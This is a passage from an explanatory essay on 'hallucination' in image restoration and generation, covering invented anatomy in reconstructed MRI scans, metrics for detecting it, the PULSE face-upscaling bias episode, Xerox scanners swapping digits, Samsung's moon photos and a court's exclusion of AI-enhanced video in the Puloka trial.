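Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, report on a contest to reconstruct brain scans from incomplete measurements. The organisers, from Facebook AI Research and New York University's medical school, started with complete scans, discarded about three quarters or seven eighths of the measurements, and gave competitors the rest. The organisers could then compare each reconstruction with the complete scan.

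Eight groups submitted 19 entries. The organisers chose finalists by structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small areas and equals 1 for a perfect match. Six radiologists then ranked the finalists by how well their images showed disease.

Some finalists had invented anatomy. One program, working from a quarter of the measurements, drew a blood vessel that did not exist, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the signal. Another, working from only an eighth, drew a bright line that looked like a fluid-filled cleft. A third added either a prominent vessel or a sulcus, one of the grooves in the brain's surface. In some cases a program made an abnormality look like normal anatomy. That seems to me the most dangerous of these errors, because it removes what would have made a radiologist look more closely.

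These pictures had high SSIM scores. Yet the radiologists ranked the finalist with the highest SSIM first in 16 of the 18 cases they examined. The score evidently reflected overall quality well but was a poor guide to whether a particular vessel existed. Muckley and colleagues called the hallucinations unacceptable and knew of no automatic way to detect them. They gave examples but no rate, so the contest doesn't show how common such errors were. Several radiologists would not have accepted any of the pictures made from an eighth of the data.

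Reconstruction can also falsify anatomy by removing real details. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) includes a knee scan in which the program had removed evidence of a torn meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the joint.

Facebook AI Research was using "hallucination" for a fault in scans seven months before it announced that chatbots "hallucinate knowledge". ChatGPT was still two years from release, so the publicity around it cannot be why medical imaging researchers began using the word for a fault.

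### What the scanner measured and what the prior supplied

A false vessel may come from the prior, from noise or from a fault in the scanner. In *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020) proposed separating these causes by dividing an image into the part the scanner measured and the part it could not measure.

Suppose a scanner records only the average of two neighbouring pixels. Their true values are 30 and 70, so it records 50. The measured part of the picture is then 50 and 50. The rest, −20 and +20, averages to zero, so the scanner cannot detect it. Mathematicians call this the null component, and only a prior can supply it. Here are four possible restorations:

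| Restored pixels | Measured part | Part supplied by the prior | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 | Blur, but no hallucination |
| 35, 65 | 50, 50 | −15, +15 | Slight error in the supplied part |
| 80, 20 | 50, 50 | +30, −30 | Large error in the supplied part |
| 50, 90 | 70, 70 | −20, +20 | Error in the measured part |

Anyone can catch the fourth error by averaging the two pixels and comparing the result with the scanner's reading. The third restoration passes that test, even though it puts the bright pixel on the wrong side.

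For a whole picture, Bhadra and colleagues define two hallucination maps:

$$H_{\text{meas}}=\hat\theta_{\text{meas}}-\hat\theta_{\text{tp}}\qquad\qquad H_{\text{null}}=\mathbb{1}(\hat\theta_{\text{null}})\odot\big(\hat\theta_{\text{null}}-\theta_{\text{null}}\big)$$

$\theta$ is the true picture, $\hat\theta$ is the restoration, and $\hat\theta_{\text{tp}}$ is the picture calculated from the measurements without any prior. The factor $\mathbb{1}$ sets the second map to zero wherever the program has supplied nothing, so the first row of the table counts as blur. In a real scanner, the null component can also include patterns that the scanner measures too weakly to recover from the noise.

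Only the second map requires ground truth. A hospital that has taken a fast scan has no complete scan to compare it with, so it can't calculate the second map for that patient. Researchers can still use the second map to find out how a program tends to fail.

Bhadra and colleagues used simulated scans that kept a third of the measurements to compare a network trained on 2,500 pictures of adult brains with two methods that used no training pictures. In the areas where each method hallucinated most, the network had a median structural similarity (SSIM) score of 0.84 on adult brains, compared with 0.71 and 0.73 for the others. Its advantage almost disappeared on scans from a study of children with epilepsy, taken with different equipment, where it scored 0.75 and the others 0.73 and 0.76. In at least one of these scans, the network produced false structures that the other two methods did not.

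Another false structure appeared in the pictures from all three methods. It came from noise in the measurements, so by this definition it was not a hallucination. The distinction helps an engineer decide whether to fix the prior or the scanner, but it makes no difference to a patient whose doctor mistakes the structure for disease.

The paper also has a documented link to the approving sense of the word, which the early work on text lacks. Bhadra and colleagues cite Baker and Kanade's 2002 paper and say that they want a definition consistent with hallucination in super-resolution. They keep the idea of detail that the input does not contain, but their maps show only where that detail is wrong. Cohen, Luck and Honari, by contrast, cite no earlier work on hallucination, so the fault sense probably entered medical imaging by more than one route.

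### Scoring hallucinations in photographs

Programs that enlarge ordinary photographs developed a similar problem as they got better at producing sharp detail. *Hallucination Score* (2025), by researchers at Samsung and the University of Waterloo, shows a program covering a stone with feathers. In other enlargements, people appear on the side of a train, and a portrait of a person replaces a framed picture of a dog. The researchers thought such errors would annoy users of a phone's digital zoom more than blur does.

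Their definition has two parts:

1. Anything in the enlargement that could not plausibly be present in the low-resolution input is a hallucination. Some realistic kind of shrinking and blurring must be able to turn the enlargement back into the input.
2. Detail that differs from the true image is a hallucination to the extent that people would recognise it as anomalous. Blur and small changes of texture count for little, while a change in what the scene shows counts for a lot.

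The first part resembles a rule that Baker and Kanade had built into their formula. The second depends on human judgement, and asking people about every picture is slow. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures as well as text. They gave it the small input, the enlargement, the true image and instructions. It returned a score from 1 (severe hallucination) to 5 (little or none), with an explanation.

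To check the scores, 11 people rated 276 enlargements from three programs. GPT-4o's scores were about as far from the group's average as a typical person's were. The comparison slightly favors the people, because the average included each person's own rating. Repeating the scoring six times on 3,000 pictures changed the results very little. These results are reasonable evidence that the model can stand in for a human rater, but like people, it will be prone to accept wrong detail that looks natural.

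The 3,000 test pictures gave these average results:

| Method | Hallucination Score (higher is better) | Peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher is more accurate) | MUSIQ (higher looks better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic (smooth interpolation) | 4.67 | 25.04 | 19.86 |
| Swin2SR | 3.38 | 25.75 | 44.37 |
| StableSR | 3.36 | 23.26 | 65.92 |
| SeeSR | 2.99 | 23.68 | 68.67 |
| SeeSR after retraining | 3.85 | 23.02 | 70.33 |

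MUSIQ rates the quality of a picture without comparing it to the original. It correlated negatively with the Hallucination Score, so pictures it rated higher tended to contain more hallucination. Smooth interpolation, the blurriest method, had the best Hallucination Score in the table.

To reduce hallucination, the researchers needed a score that they could use directly in training, and GPT-4o's was too expensive and awkward for that. They used networks that summarise the content of a picture as a list of numbers, and rewarded the program when the lists for its enlargement and the true image pointed in similar directions:

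$$r=\cos\big(g(\text{enlargement}),\,g(\text{true image})\big)+\lambda\cos\big(M(\text{enlargement}),\,M(\text{true image})\big)$$

Here $g$ is the content network and $M$ is MUSIQ, which is included with a small weight $\lambda$ to stop the program from increasing its reward by blurring images. $M$ was necessary because in one test without it, the Hallucination Score rose to 4.25 but MUSIQ fell from 68.67 to 31.72.

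With both terms, 200 rounds of training raised SeeSR's score from 2.99 to 3.85, indicating less hallucination, and made its pictures look slightly better. But the peak signal-to-noise ratio fell by an amount that corresponds to about 16 per cent more squared error, so the pictures were further from the originals by that measure. The content networks were also an imperfect substitute for GPT-4o, since the best of them had a correlation of only 0.35 with its scores across the four programs.

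The researchers acknowledged that their method reduces only "visually implausible hallucinations while plausible ones may still show up". That is acceptable in a holiday photograph, where few people mind if the program replaces gravel with convincing but slightly different gravel. In a medical scan, convincing false detail is the worst kind, because a radiologist would probably discount a vessel that looked like feathers but might act on a realistic one.

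### Hallucinations made to order

Testing whether a quality measure can detect convincing errors requires many pictures with errors in known locations. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) first asked two experts to mark hallucinations in 50 images. The experts' agreement was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the researchers built a program to create hallucinations in known places.

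Kim and colleagues divided these hallucinations into the two types that Maynez and her colleagues had named for summaries. In image restoration, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the measurements, like the fourth row in the two-pixel example. An extrinsic one fits the measurements but is still wrong, like the third row. Kim and colleagues credit the division to earlier work on scans, including Bhadra's, but they also cite tests of hallucination in language models, so the vocabulary for faults in text had reached image restoration by then.

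HalluGen starts with a diffusion program for restoring pictures. After each round of noise removal, the program normally adjusts the picture to fit the measurements better. To make an intrinsic hallucination, HalluGen reverses that adjustment inside a few small patches:

$$x_{t-1}=\mu(x_t)-\lambda\,\nabla\big\|(1-m)\odot(y-A(\hat x_0))\big\|^2+\gamma\,\nabla\big\|m\odot(y-A(\hat x_0))\big\|^2$$

Here $\mu(x_t)$ is the picture after one round of noise removal, $\hat x_0$ is the current estimate of the finished picture, $A$ is the blurring and shrinking that produced the measurements $y$, and $m$ is 1 inside the chosen patches and 0 elsewhere. The minus sign reduces the mismatch outside the patches, and the plus sign increases it inside them. The formula omits a little random noise added at each step. The program keeps removing noise as it would from a real brain scan, so the altered patches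 still look like brain.

HalluGen creates an extrinsic hallucination by keeping the whole picture consistent with the measurements while pushing the patches away from the true image in both pixels and content. The extrinsic patches fitted the measurements slightly better than the ordinary restorations did, so no check against the measurements could have exposed them.

The researchers altered each of 1,450 brain images separately in each of the two ways and kept an ordinary restoration as well, for 4,350 pictures in total. Two experts who tried to tell HalluGen's pictures from ordinary restorations were right 50.5 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

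Kim and colleagues then tested how well various quality measures, all of which use the true image, distinguished the altered pictures from clean ones. The table shows how often each measure rated a random hallucinated picture worse than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The last column covers 300 hand-labelled pictures from real restoration programs.

| Measure | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Real restorations |
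|---|---|---|---|
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| SSIM at several scales | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS (compares features found by a network) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE, using the network ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE, using the network DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The standard measures fail largely because they average over the whole picture. An image of 256 by 256 has 65,536 pixels, and a false structure 20 pixels across may cover only 400. If each of those 400 is wrong by 40 grey levels, the average squared error is the same as if every pixel in the image were off by about 3 levels. A viewer would hardly notice a 3-level error spread across the image, but the false structure might look like a lesion.

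SHAFE, the researchers' own measure, gives the worst patches the most weight. If $\delta_i$ is the difference in content between patch $i$ and the true image, then

$$\text{SHAFE}=\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{\delta_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\delta_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose 99 patches differ from the truth by 0.05 and one differs by 0.65. The ordinary average is 0.056, barely above the 0.05 it would be without the bad patch. With $\tau$ set to 0.1, SHAFE is about 0.53.

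SHAFE was clearly better on the artificial hallucinations. On the real restorations, its performance depended on the network it used to compare content, and with ResNet50 it did no better than the peak signal-to-noise ratio. The labels for those restorations also came from people, whose judgements had been very inconsistent in the first experiment.

Hospitals need a detector that works without the true image. Kim and colleagues trained one on HalluGen's images, giving it only the restoration and the measurements. It scored 0.91 for intrinsic hallucinations and 0.77 for extrinsic ones, but 0.73 for real restorations. That is much better than chance, but the detector is still too unreliable to clear a scan on its own.

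### Convincing errors in newer work

Definitions from 2026 explicitly count convincing errors as hallucinations. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes Type I hallucinations, which a viewer can often spot from the restored image alone, from Type II, which look reasonable but differ from the true image. Blur and missing texture do not necessarily count as either type.

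Excluding blur from the definition of hallucination works better for photographs than for scans, where a program may smooth away a small lesion. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also counts the removal of a true structure as a hallucination. All four researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, although their paper states that it does not represent the agency's policy. In one example, an enlarged CT scan shows two loops of bowel where the patient has one continuous loop. The researchers argue that none of the usual tests for medical images was designed to find such errors.

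Kc and colleagues' own test compares a restored scan with a reference scan, one small patch at a time. It separates each patch into coarse and fine patterns and finds the level of detail at which the two scans stop matching. Even good restorations differ from the reference in the finest patterns, which are mostly noise, so the test flags a patch only if the mismatch begins at patterns coarser than a certain limit. They chose that limit using hallucinations they had marked in five images.

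They tried the test on a program that had learned to enlarge smooth-looking CT scans. The test flagged 451 of 12,032 patches (3.7 per cent) in smooth scans, and 787 (6.5 per cent) when the same patient's scans had been processed to look sharper. The increase is plausible, because the program had not trained on sharp scans. But the five images used to set the limit also came from that patient, so the result is weak evidence of how the test would perform on other people. The test also needs a reference scan, so it can only check programs before hospitals use them.

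*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study of faster MRI scans that used an AI method called Deep Resolve Boost. New artefacts appeared in 84.8 per cent of the accelerated scan sequences, although 94.5 per cent had good or fair image quality. Iagaru and colleagues take this as evidence that hallucinations are not rare, but the 84.8 per cent includes artefacts of every kind, so it is not a rate of invented anatomy. Their two illustrations are better evidence, because both patients' accelerated scans had new marks in the temporal lobes that could have passed for disease, and other images from the same examinations confirmed that there were no lesions there.

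The paper introduces its subject by mentioning that Cambridge Dictionary chose "hallucinate" as its word of the year, so mathematicians were now using the fame chatbots had given the word to explain a fault in scans.

Their main result limits the size of the false details a program can produce when more than one realistic picture fits the measurements. Suppose the measurements fit a brain with a small lesion as well as they fit the same brain without it. A program that always returns the same picture for those measurements will be wrong in one of the two cases. If the two most different realistic pictures that fit are a distance $D$ apart, any program that returns realistic, consistent and nearly identical answers must sometimes produce false details of any size up to $D/2$. It can never produce one larger than the greatest value of $D$ across all sets of measurements.

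A program can return several different pictures instead of choosing one, which leaves the doctor to decide between them. Otherwise, the only way to lower the limit is to change what the scanner measures. That may mean collecting more data, which would use up some of the time the program was meant to save.

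## Enhanced pictures taken as records

A hospital that doubts a restored scan can scan the patient again, but a past robbery can't be refilmed. A court in Washington State has rejected an enhanced video even though nobody tried to pass it off as the original. The case counts against the view that the guesses a program adds to old footage are harmless if they are honestly labeled. Still, much of what has gone wrong with enhanced pictures does come from presenting such guesses as something the camera recorded.

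### A face that fits and is still wrong

Most super-resolution programs start from the small picture and add detail to it. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) instead used an existing program that generated sharp faces of imaginary people, and searched its output for a face that would match the small picture when shrunk.

The generator, StyleGAN, came from Nvidia. It turns a list of 512 numbers into a portrait of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and a different list gives a different face. PULSE starts with a random list, shrinks the resulting portrait and measures how far it is from the input. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce the difference. A hundred such steps take about five seconds. The aim is to find a list $z$ for which

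$$\big\|DS(G(z))-I_{LR}\big\|_p^p\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{and}\qquad\|z\|=\sqrt d$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $DS$ is the shrinking step, $I_{LR}$ is the small input, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest mismatch allowed. The second condition keeps the output looking like a face. A random list of $d$ numbers from a bell curve nearly always has a length (the square root of the sum of the squares) close to $\sqrt d$, or about 22.6 when $d$ is 512. StyleGAN was trained on such lists, so a much shorter or longer one may not produce a face.

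In the most ambitious tests, the input measured 16 by 16 pixels, and PULSE supplied 4,096 pixels for every one it received.

Unlike Baker and Kanade, who also checked enlargements against the original photographs, Menon and colleagues counted an output as correct if it looked realistic and shrank to the input. They had 40 people rate eightfold enlargements from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and put the accuracy scores in an appendix:

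| Picture | Average rating | Peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher is more accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 3.74 | – |
| PULSE | 3.60 | 22.01 |
| FSRGAN | 2.92 | 24.55 |
| FSRNet | 2.77 | 25.93 |
| Bicubic (smooth interpolation) | 1.34 | 23.40 |

The raters thought PULSE's faces nearly as good as real photographs, but pixel by pixel the faces were less accurate than a smooth blur. PULSE's squared error was about two and a half times FSRNet's, whereas by Blau and Michaeli's theorem even perfect realism requires at most double. Menon and colleagues wrote that the accuracy scores had no meaningful implications for their work because they had not been aiming for accuracy. That is reasonable for a program that draws imaginary people, but the paper reports no other scores comparing the output with the person in the photograph.

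In June 2020 a picture made with PULSE spread on Twitter. Vice reported that Face Depixelizer, an online tool that used the algorithm, had turned a pixelated but recognisable photograph of Barack Obama into a sharp portrait of a white man. By PULSE's standard, a portrait of a white stranger is correct as long as it shrinks to the same pixelated image, but the tool's name suggested that it would recover the original face. A post about the incident on the blog AI Weirdness was titled *Depixellation? Or hallucination?* Baker and Kanade had used "hallucination" for their own method, but the word could now describe an enlarged face as a failure.

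### Where the white faces came from

Menon and colleagues responded on GitHub, in a statement quoted in a news report preserved in the AI Incident Database. They agreed that PULSE produced white faces "much more frequently than faces of people of color", and thought it had probably inherited the bias from StyleGAN's training data. They added an investigation of the bias to the paper, and a model card, a short statement of a program's purpose and limits.

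One possible cause was that the search failed more often for people of colour. The first version of the code returned a face even when none fitted, instead of reporting "no image found". On a more varied set of photographs, PULSE found a fitting face for 79.2 per cent of Black people, 83.4 per cent of white people and 90.2 per cent of Latino people. Menon and colleagues did not think these differences were the main cause. Starting the search from many random points also made no apparent difference. The remaining possible cause was StyleGAN itself. The Register cited research in which 72.6 per cent of StyleGAN's faces were white and 10.1 per cent were Black.

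According to The Gradient, an online AI magazine, the picture also started an argument about bias in general. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that machine-learning systems are biased when their data is biased. Timnit Gebru, who studies fairness in AI, objected that data is not the only cause. LeCun replied that he had been talking about this case.

The paper gives some support to both views. StyleGAN's output was heavily skewed, as LeCun's explanation requires. But Menon and colleagues point out that generators of this kind may not reproduce the full variety of their training pictures, a fault of the method that would exaggerate any skew in the data. Almost 90 per cent of the faces in the standard test collection were white, so a biased program could do well on it without anyone noticing the bias.

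Better data would not have solved the whole problem. A generator trained on perfectly balanced data might have turned the pixelated picture of Obama into a Black man's face, but that face would almost certainly not have been Obama's.

In the model card, Menon and colleagues warn that PULSE "will not help identify or reconstruct the original image". They describe the version with faces as purely an art project, which rules out the surveillance work that Baker and Kanade had in mind. They also write that PULSE demonstrates that nobody can recognise a face from a blurred picture, because many different faces look the same once shrunk. The Obama picture is a counterexample, since people could recognise him before the enhancement but not after. A blurred picture can't single out one face among all possible faces, but it may be enough to choose between a few known ones. Turning it into a sharp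 portrait of a stranger hides the information needed to make that choice.

### Scanners that swapped digits

People are less likely to notice a wrong digit than a wrong face. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, David Kriesel describes a building plan whose numbers changed when it was scanned on a Xerox WorkCentre in July 2013. The scan labelled one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. In a table of costs, 65 had become 85, which was noticed only because such tables are usually in ascending order.

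The error came from compression, not text recognition, which Kriesel had switched off. To save space, the scanner cut the page into small patches, grouped those that looked alike and stored one patch for each group. If it put a small 6 into a group of 8s, a sharp 8 from elsewhere on the page appeared in its place. A safer version of the technique also stores the difference between each patch and its substitute, so the 6 can be restored. Kriesel concluded that Xerox had left this step out. The scanner had not learned anything from data, but it did have a prior that nearly identical marks are the same character.

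Xerox had warned users, but few are likely to have noticed. On 6 August a Xerox vice-president told Kriesel that the company knew characters could change under the "normal" compression setting. The manual, which ran to about 300 pages, had two notices about this, and the machine's settings menu had another. Xerox's own support staff had not known about the problem. The company recommended the "higher" setting and assured customers that the factory settings were safe. After a clarification from Xerox, HuffPost added a correction to *Xerox Machines Randomly Changing Numbers On Documents Says Researcher David Kriesel*, stating that the problem affected only scanners, and only if users changed two settings.

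This reassurance was wrong. On 9 August Kriesel reproduced the error at the "higher" setting, and within days Xerox confirmed that a software bug had been able to alter numbers at every compression setting for eight years. On 22 August it began releasing patches that removed the pattern matching altogether, but hundreds of thousands of machines needed them and Xerox had no central list of customers. Even an accurate warning in the settings menu would not have reached many of the people at risk, because someone who receives a scanned invoice never sees the scanner's settings.

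Kriesel was right that a scan from the affected machines offers no way to tell a genuine 8 from a substituted one. He argued that these scans therefore have no legal value, even if every digit is right, because nobody can prove what was on the original page. That conclusion, part of a legal evaluation he himself called amateurish, is too sweeping, since courts often accept evidence that may contain errors.

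### The moon, and Google's rule for people

When Samsung's phones photographed the moon, they added detail that was probably true. *A Noise Free Moon* (Treccani, 2024) describes a 2023 advertisement for the Galaxy S23 Ultra in which the phone captures a sharp, highly detailed moon. To test where such detail came from, a Reddit user called ibreakphotos blurred a picture of the moon on a laptop, then photographed it from a distance in a dark room, according to Tom's Guide's *Samsung responds to fake moon photo accusations*. The phone's picture had detail that was missing from the blurred one.

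Samsung (2024) explains that its phones have been able to recognise the moon since the Galaxy S21. According to BGR's *Samsung Attempts To Explain Its Fake Moon Photos*, the phone then takes several pictures and merges them into a brighter one with less noise, and a neural network removes the remaining noise and enhances the details. In a statement in PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023), the company denied "image overlaying" and pointed out that users can switch the feature off.

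The denial may be true, but it does not resolve the complaint, because a network that has learned what the moon looks like can add craters in the right places without pasting in a stored photograph, just as StyleGAN can generate a face without copying one.

Samsung also promised to reduce any confusion between photographing the real moon and photographing a picture of it. Laptop Mag's *Samsung refutes 'fake' Moon shot claims* read this as implying that the test was unfair, and found the implication believable. But researchers, including Baker and Kanade, routinely test programs on degraded copies of known pictures. The test is limited because it does not show how much the phone adds to a photograph of the actual moon, when the merged pictures may contain more real detail.

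The moon always turns nearly the same side towards the Earth, so a crater that the network adds from its training is likely to be in the right place, much like the correct election year in the summary about Zac Goldsmith. Few people who want a pretty photograph of the moon will mind the addition. But the picture could not reliably show whether a new bright spot had appeared on the moon that night, because the network might have removed the spot as noise. The misleading presentation was mainly in the advertisement, which credited the phone's camera with detail that may have come from its software.

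Google took more precautions with the Pixel 10 Pro in 2025. Android Authority explains that the company's earlier zoom used tiny shifts between successive frames to recover real detail. The new Pro Res Zoom, which works at magnifications of 30 to 100, uses generative AI. The Verge reported that if the phone detects a person in the picture, it enhances everything except that person. It therefore abstains where an invention could do the most harm. Android Authority demonstrated the risk by using one diffusion algorithm to enlarge the same person eight times, which produced faces with slightly different eyes, eyebrows, hairlines and bone structure.

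Google also labels the results. Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10* describes Content Credentials, an industry standard for recording how a picture was made. The camera app stores these credentials in each photograph, and pictures from Pro Res Zoom are labelled "edited with AI tools". This is much better than a notice in a manual because the label is stored in the file. But it does not show which details the program invented, and a screenshot of the picture is a new file without the label.

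The exemption for people does not cover everything that can identify them. In early samples that Android Authority reported on, the zoom failed on fine text and artwork, and turned figures into sharpened blobs. Viewers can see that a mangled sign is wrong, but a better program might produce a legible number plate with one wrong digit, which would match somebody else's car.

### The video in the Puloka trial

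In 2021 a shooting at a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington, killed three people. The state charged Joshua Puloka with their murders, and his lawyers argued that he had fired in self-defence (SiliconANGLE, 2024). A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on a phone. The original video was already in evidence, but the defence also wanted the jury to see an enhanced version.

The defence's expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, had worked with video since 1993 and considered himself a videographer and filmmaker. According to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*, he acknowledged that he had no forensic training. He had used AI software from Topaz Labs to increase the resolution, sharpen the picture and smooth the edges of objects, then processed the result in an Adobe program. Topaz Labs said it strongly recommended against using its AI technology for forensic or legal work.

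The law firm Greenberg Traurig's account of the ruling, *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, lists the objections of a certified forensic video analyst called by the state. The enhanced video had 16 times as many pixels as the original, so 15 of every 16 were additions. The software had added information not in the original files, removed artefacts and altered shapes and colours. The analyst testified that these changes made accepted forensic analysis of the video impossible.

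Racherbaeumer could not say which videos the software had trained on or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were "opaque and proprietary".

On 29 March 2024 the judge excluded the video. Under the Frye standard, Washington courts admit evidence from a new scientific technique only if the relevant experts generally accept it. The judge decided that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts rather than film-makers. That decision probably determined the outcome, because forensic analysts had not reviewed the software, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. He also found that the video showed the AI model's estimate of what should appear rather than a reliable record of what had happened, and that arguing about the software would lead to a trial within the trial.

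The case counts against the view that the only fault lies in how enhanced pictures are presented. The defence told the court that AI had enhanced the video, so nobody would have mistaken it for the original file. But that disclosure did not distinguish recorded detail from detail the software had added. A jury deciding whether a dark shape was a hand or a gun would still not have known whether the shape's sharp edge came from the phone or the software, and even the defence's own expert could not have told them.

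Criminal Legal News calls this the first major judicial ruling on AI-enhanced video evidence. But it came from one trial court, and other judges need not follow it. The ruling also depended on what forensic analysts accepted in 2024. If they test a program and agree on its error rate, a later court could reach a different conclusion.

### Whether the evidence rules will change

In the Puloka case, the prosecution could question the expert who had used the software. The problem is harder when a party presents AI output without an expert. In an article abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule directly prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

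A proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would have closed this gap in federal courts by applying the reliability tests for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence. The proposal was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. In its May report, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) describes the response as mixed. Most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and a few thought there was not yet a problem that needed a rule. The committee rewrote the proposal but did not send it forward.

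The new draft covers evidence produced by artificial intelligence that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. The party offering it would have to show that it is helpful, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to show this, and would have to give the other side notice. The accompanying note suggests asking whether the training data represents the people involved in the case, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. The training data would be a problem for PULSE, and reproducing the output would be a problem for the software in the Puloka case.

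It is less clear whether the rule would apply to an enhanced picture. A judge might treat a sharpened video as an expert's conclusion about what the camera would have seen, or simply as a picture. The committee also has a draft rule on deepfakes (fake recordings made with AI) in reserve. It covers evidence that generative AI has fabricated "in whole or in part", which could arguably include a real photograph with an invented face. The party challenging a picture would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. The party offering it would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. But the committee saw no urgent need for this rule, since only fifteen judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfakes.

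Bellin proposes using the hearsay rule, which generally excludes second-hand statements offered as proof. The committee doubted that the rule would apply, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. But the inability to cross-examine a program could equally be a reason to exclude its output.

Neither draft is close to becoming law, so judges will have to use the existing rules for now. In June 2026, according to the law firm Proskauer, the body above the committee returned Rule 707 for further study. The committee then scheduled an October symposium to consider whether either rule was necessary, as Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* notes. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version of Rule 707 more than three years away at the earliest, and Law360's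 *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

### Leads and ordinary processing

An enhanced picture that is unfit for a jury may still help a detective. If it suggests that the lettering on a van belongs to a particular firm, the police can ask the firm where its vans were that night. The firm's records then become the evidence, and a wrong guess wastes only a telephone call. Protein designers use hallucination similarly, to generate candidates for a laboratory to test.

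A check on an enhanced picture works only if it is independent of the picture. A witness who studies a sharpened face may later recognise that face instead of the one at the scene. Running the program again and looking for recurring features is not an independent check either, because a feature shared by every result may come from the program's prior. Menon and colleagues started their search from many random points and still got mostly white faces.

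The other defence is that every camera alters what it records. Allison Johnson, in *Samsung’s Moon photos are fake*, argued that much of mobile photography is fake too, and that the moon pictures went only a little further. The technical facts partly support her. The sensor in most digital cameras measures only red, green or blue at each spot, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring spots, so about two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary snapshot are estimates.

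Those estimates rarely mislead anyone, because they rely on measurements only a pixel or two away. They may put a coloured fringe on a fence, but they won't change a man's face. PULSE had one measured pixel for every 4,096 it produced, and most of what it added came from pictures of other people. No exact point separates processing from invention, but the risk grows as a program relies less on nearby measurements and more on its prior.

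It also matters whether the original survives. Puloka's jury could still watch the bystander's video, but Xerox's scanners saved only the substituted 8, so anyone who had thrown away the paper could not check the scan.

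## Whether an image made from a prompt can be a hallucination

A restored scan can be wrong because it shows a real patient. A text-to-image program makes a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Most such programs use diffusion, removing noise from an image as the prompt directs. Because there is no original photograph to restore, it is not obvious what the picture could misrepresent.

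Suppose someone asks for a steam train crossing the Glenfinnan Viaduct in Scotland. What counts as an error depends on the reference:

| Reference | Example of an error |
|---|---|
| None, because a picture makes no claim | There can't be one |
| The prompt | The train is missing, or a cow nobody asked for is on the line |
| The world | The viaduct has two tracks, but the real one has one |
| The training data | A rigid carriage bends in the middle, as in no real footage |

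The view that a picture is not a claim holds for most pictures of dragons and many pictures of trains. A painter who gives a dragon blue scales, for example, has not made a mistake. But the view doesn't hold when people request pictures of real things and show them to others as information.

Checking an image against its prompt is the reverse of checking a caption, because the picture has to match the words. If the prompt asks for a train, the picture should include one. Extra objects are harder to judge, because a prompt of a dozen words leaves nearly all of the picture unspecified. The program has to add hills, sky and some number of carriages, so an addition is an error only if it conflicts with what the user wanted.

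### The second track at Glenfinnan

Sora, OpenAI's video generator, produced a clip of a steam train crossing the Glenfinnan Viaduct in Scotland. Network Rail's *Film* (2019) shows the real train, the Jacobite, making the same crossing. Sora's version has a second track, and its trains run on the right instead of the left. The engine has a second chimney, the carriages differ in length, and one of them bends as it rounds the curve.

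The extra track is an error only because the clip is supposed to show Glenfinnan. Plenty of viaducts carry two tracks, so it would be fine in a clip of an imaginary Highland railway. The bending carriage would be wrong on any railway. Viewers who have never been to Scotland can spot the bending carriage but not the extra track, so the track is more likely to mislead them.

*GeoFidelity-Bench* (Tan, 2026) tests whether generated street scenes resemble the places requested, comparing them with real photographs of each of 112 street blocks in 25 cities. Across six text-to-image models, adding the names of the street and neighbourhood made the pictures more like the real block, while adding GPS coordinates helped little. Generated pictures of different local blocks were still harder to tell apart than real photographs of them. A standard score for how well a picture matches its prompt barely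 predicted whether the picture matched the place.

The programs seem to fall back on what is common in pictures of cities. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025), a study of generated scenes of the United States, found that the scenes often drifted towards "coherent but incorrect visual templates", including European-looking architecture.

### Samples from the gap

Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, use a definition that needs neither a prompt nor a real place. If $q(x)$ is the probability density of real data at a possible image $x$, the hallucinations are the set

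$$H_\epsilon(q)=\{x:q(x)<\epsilon\}$$

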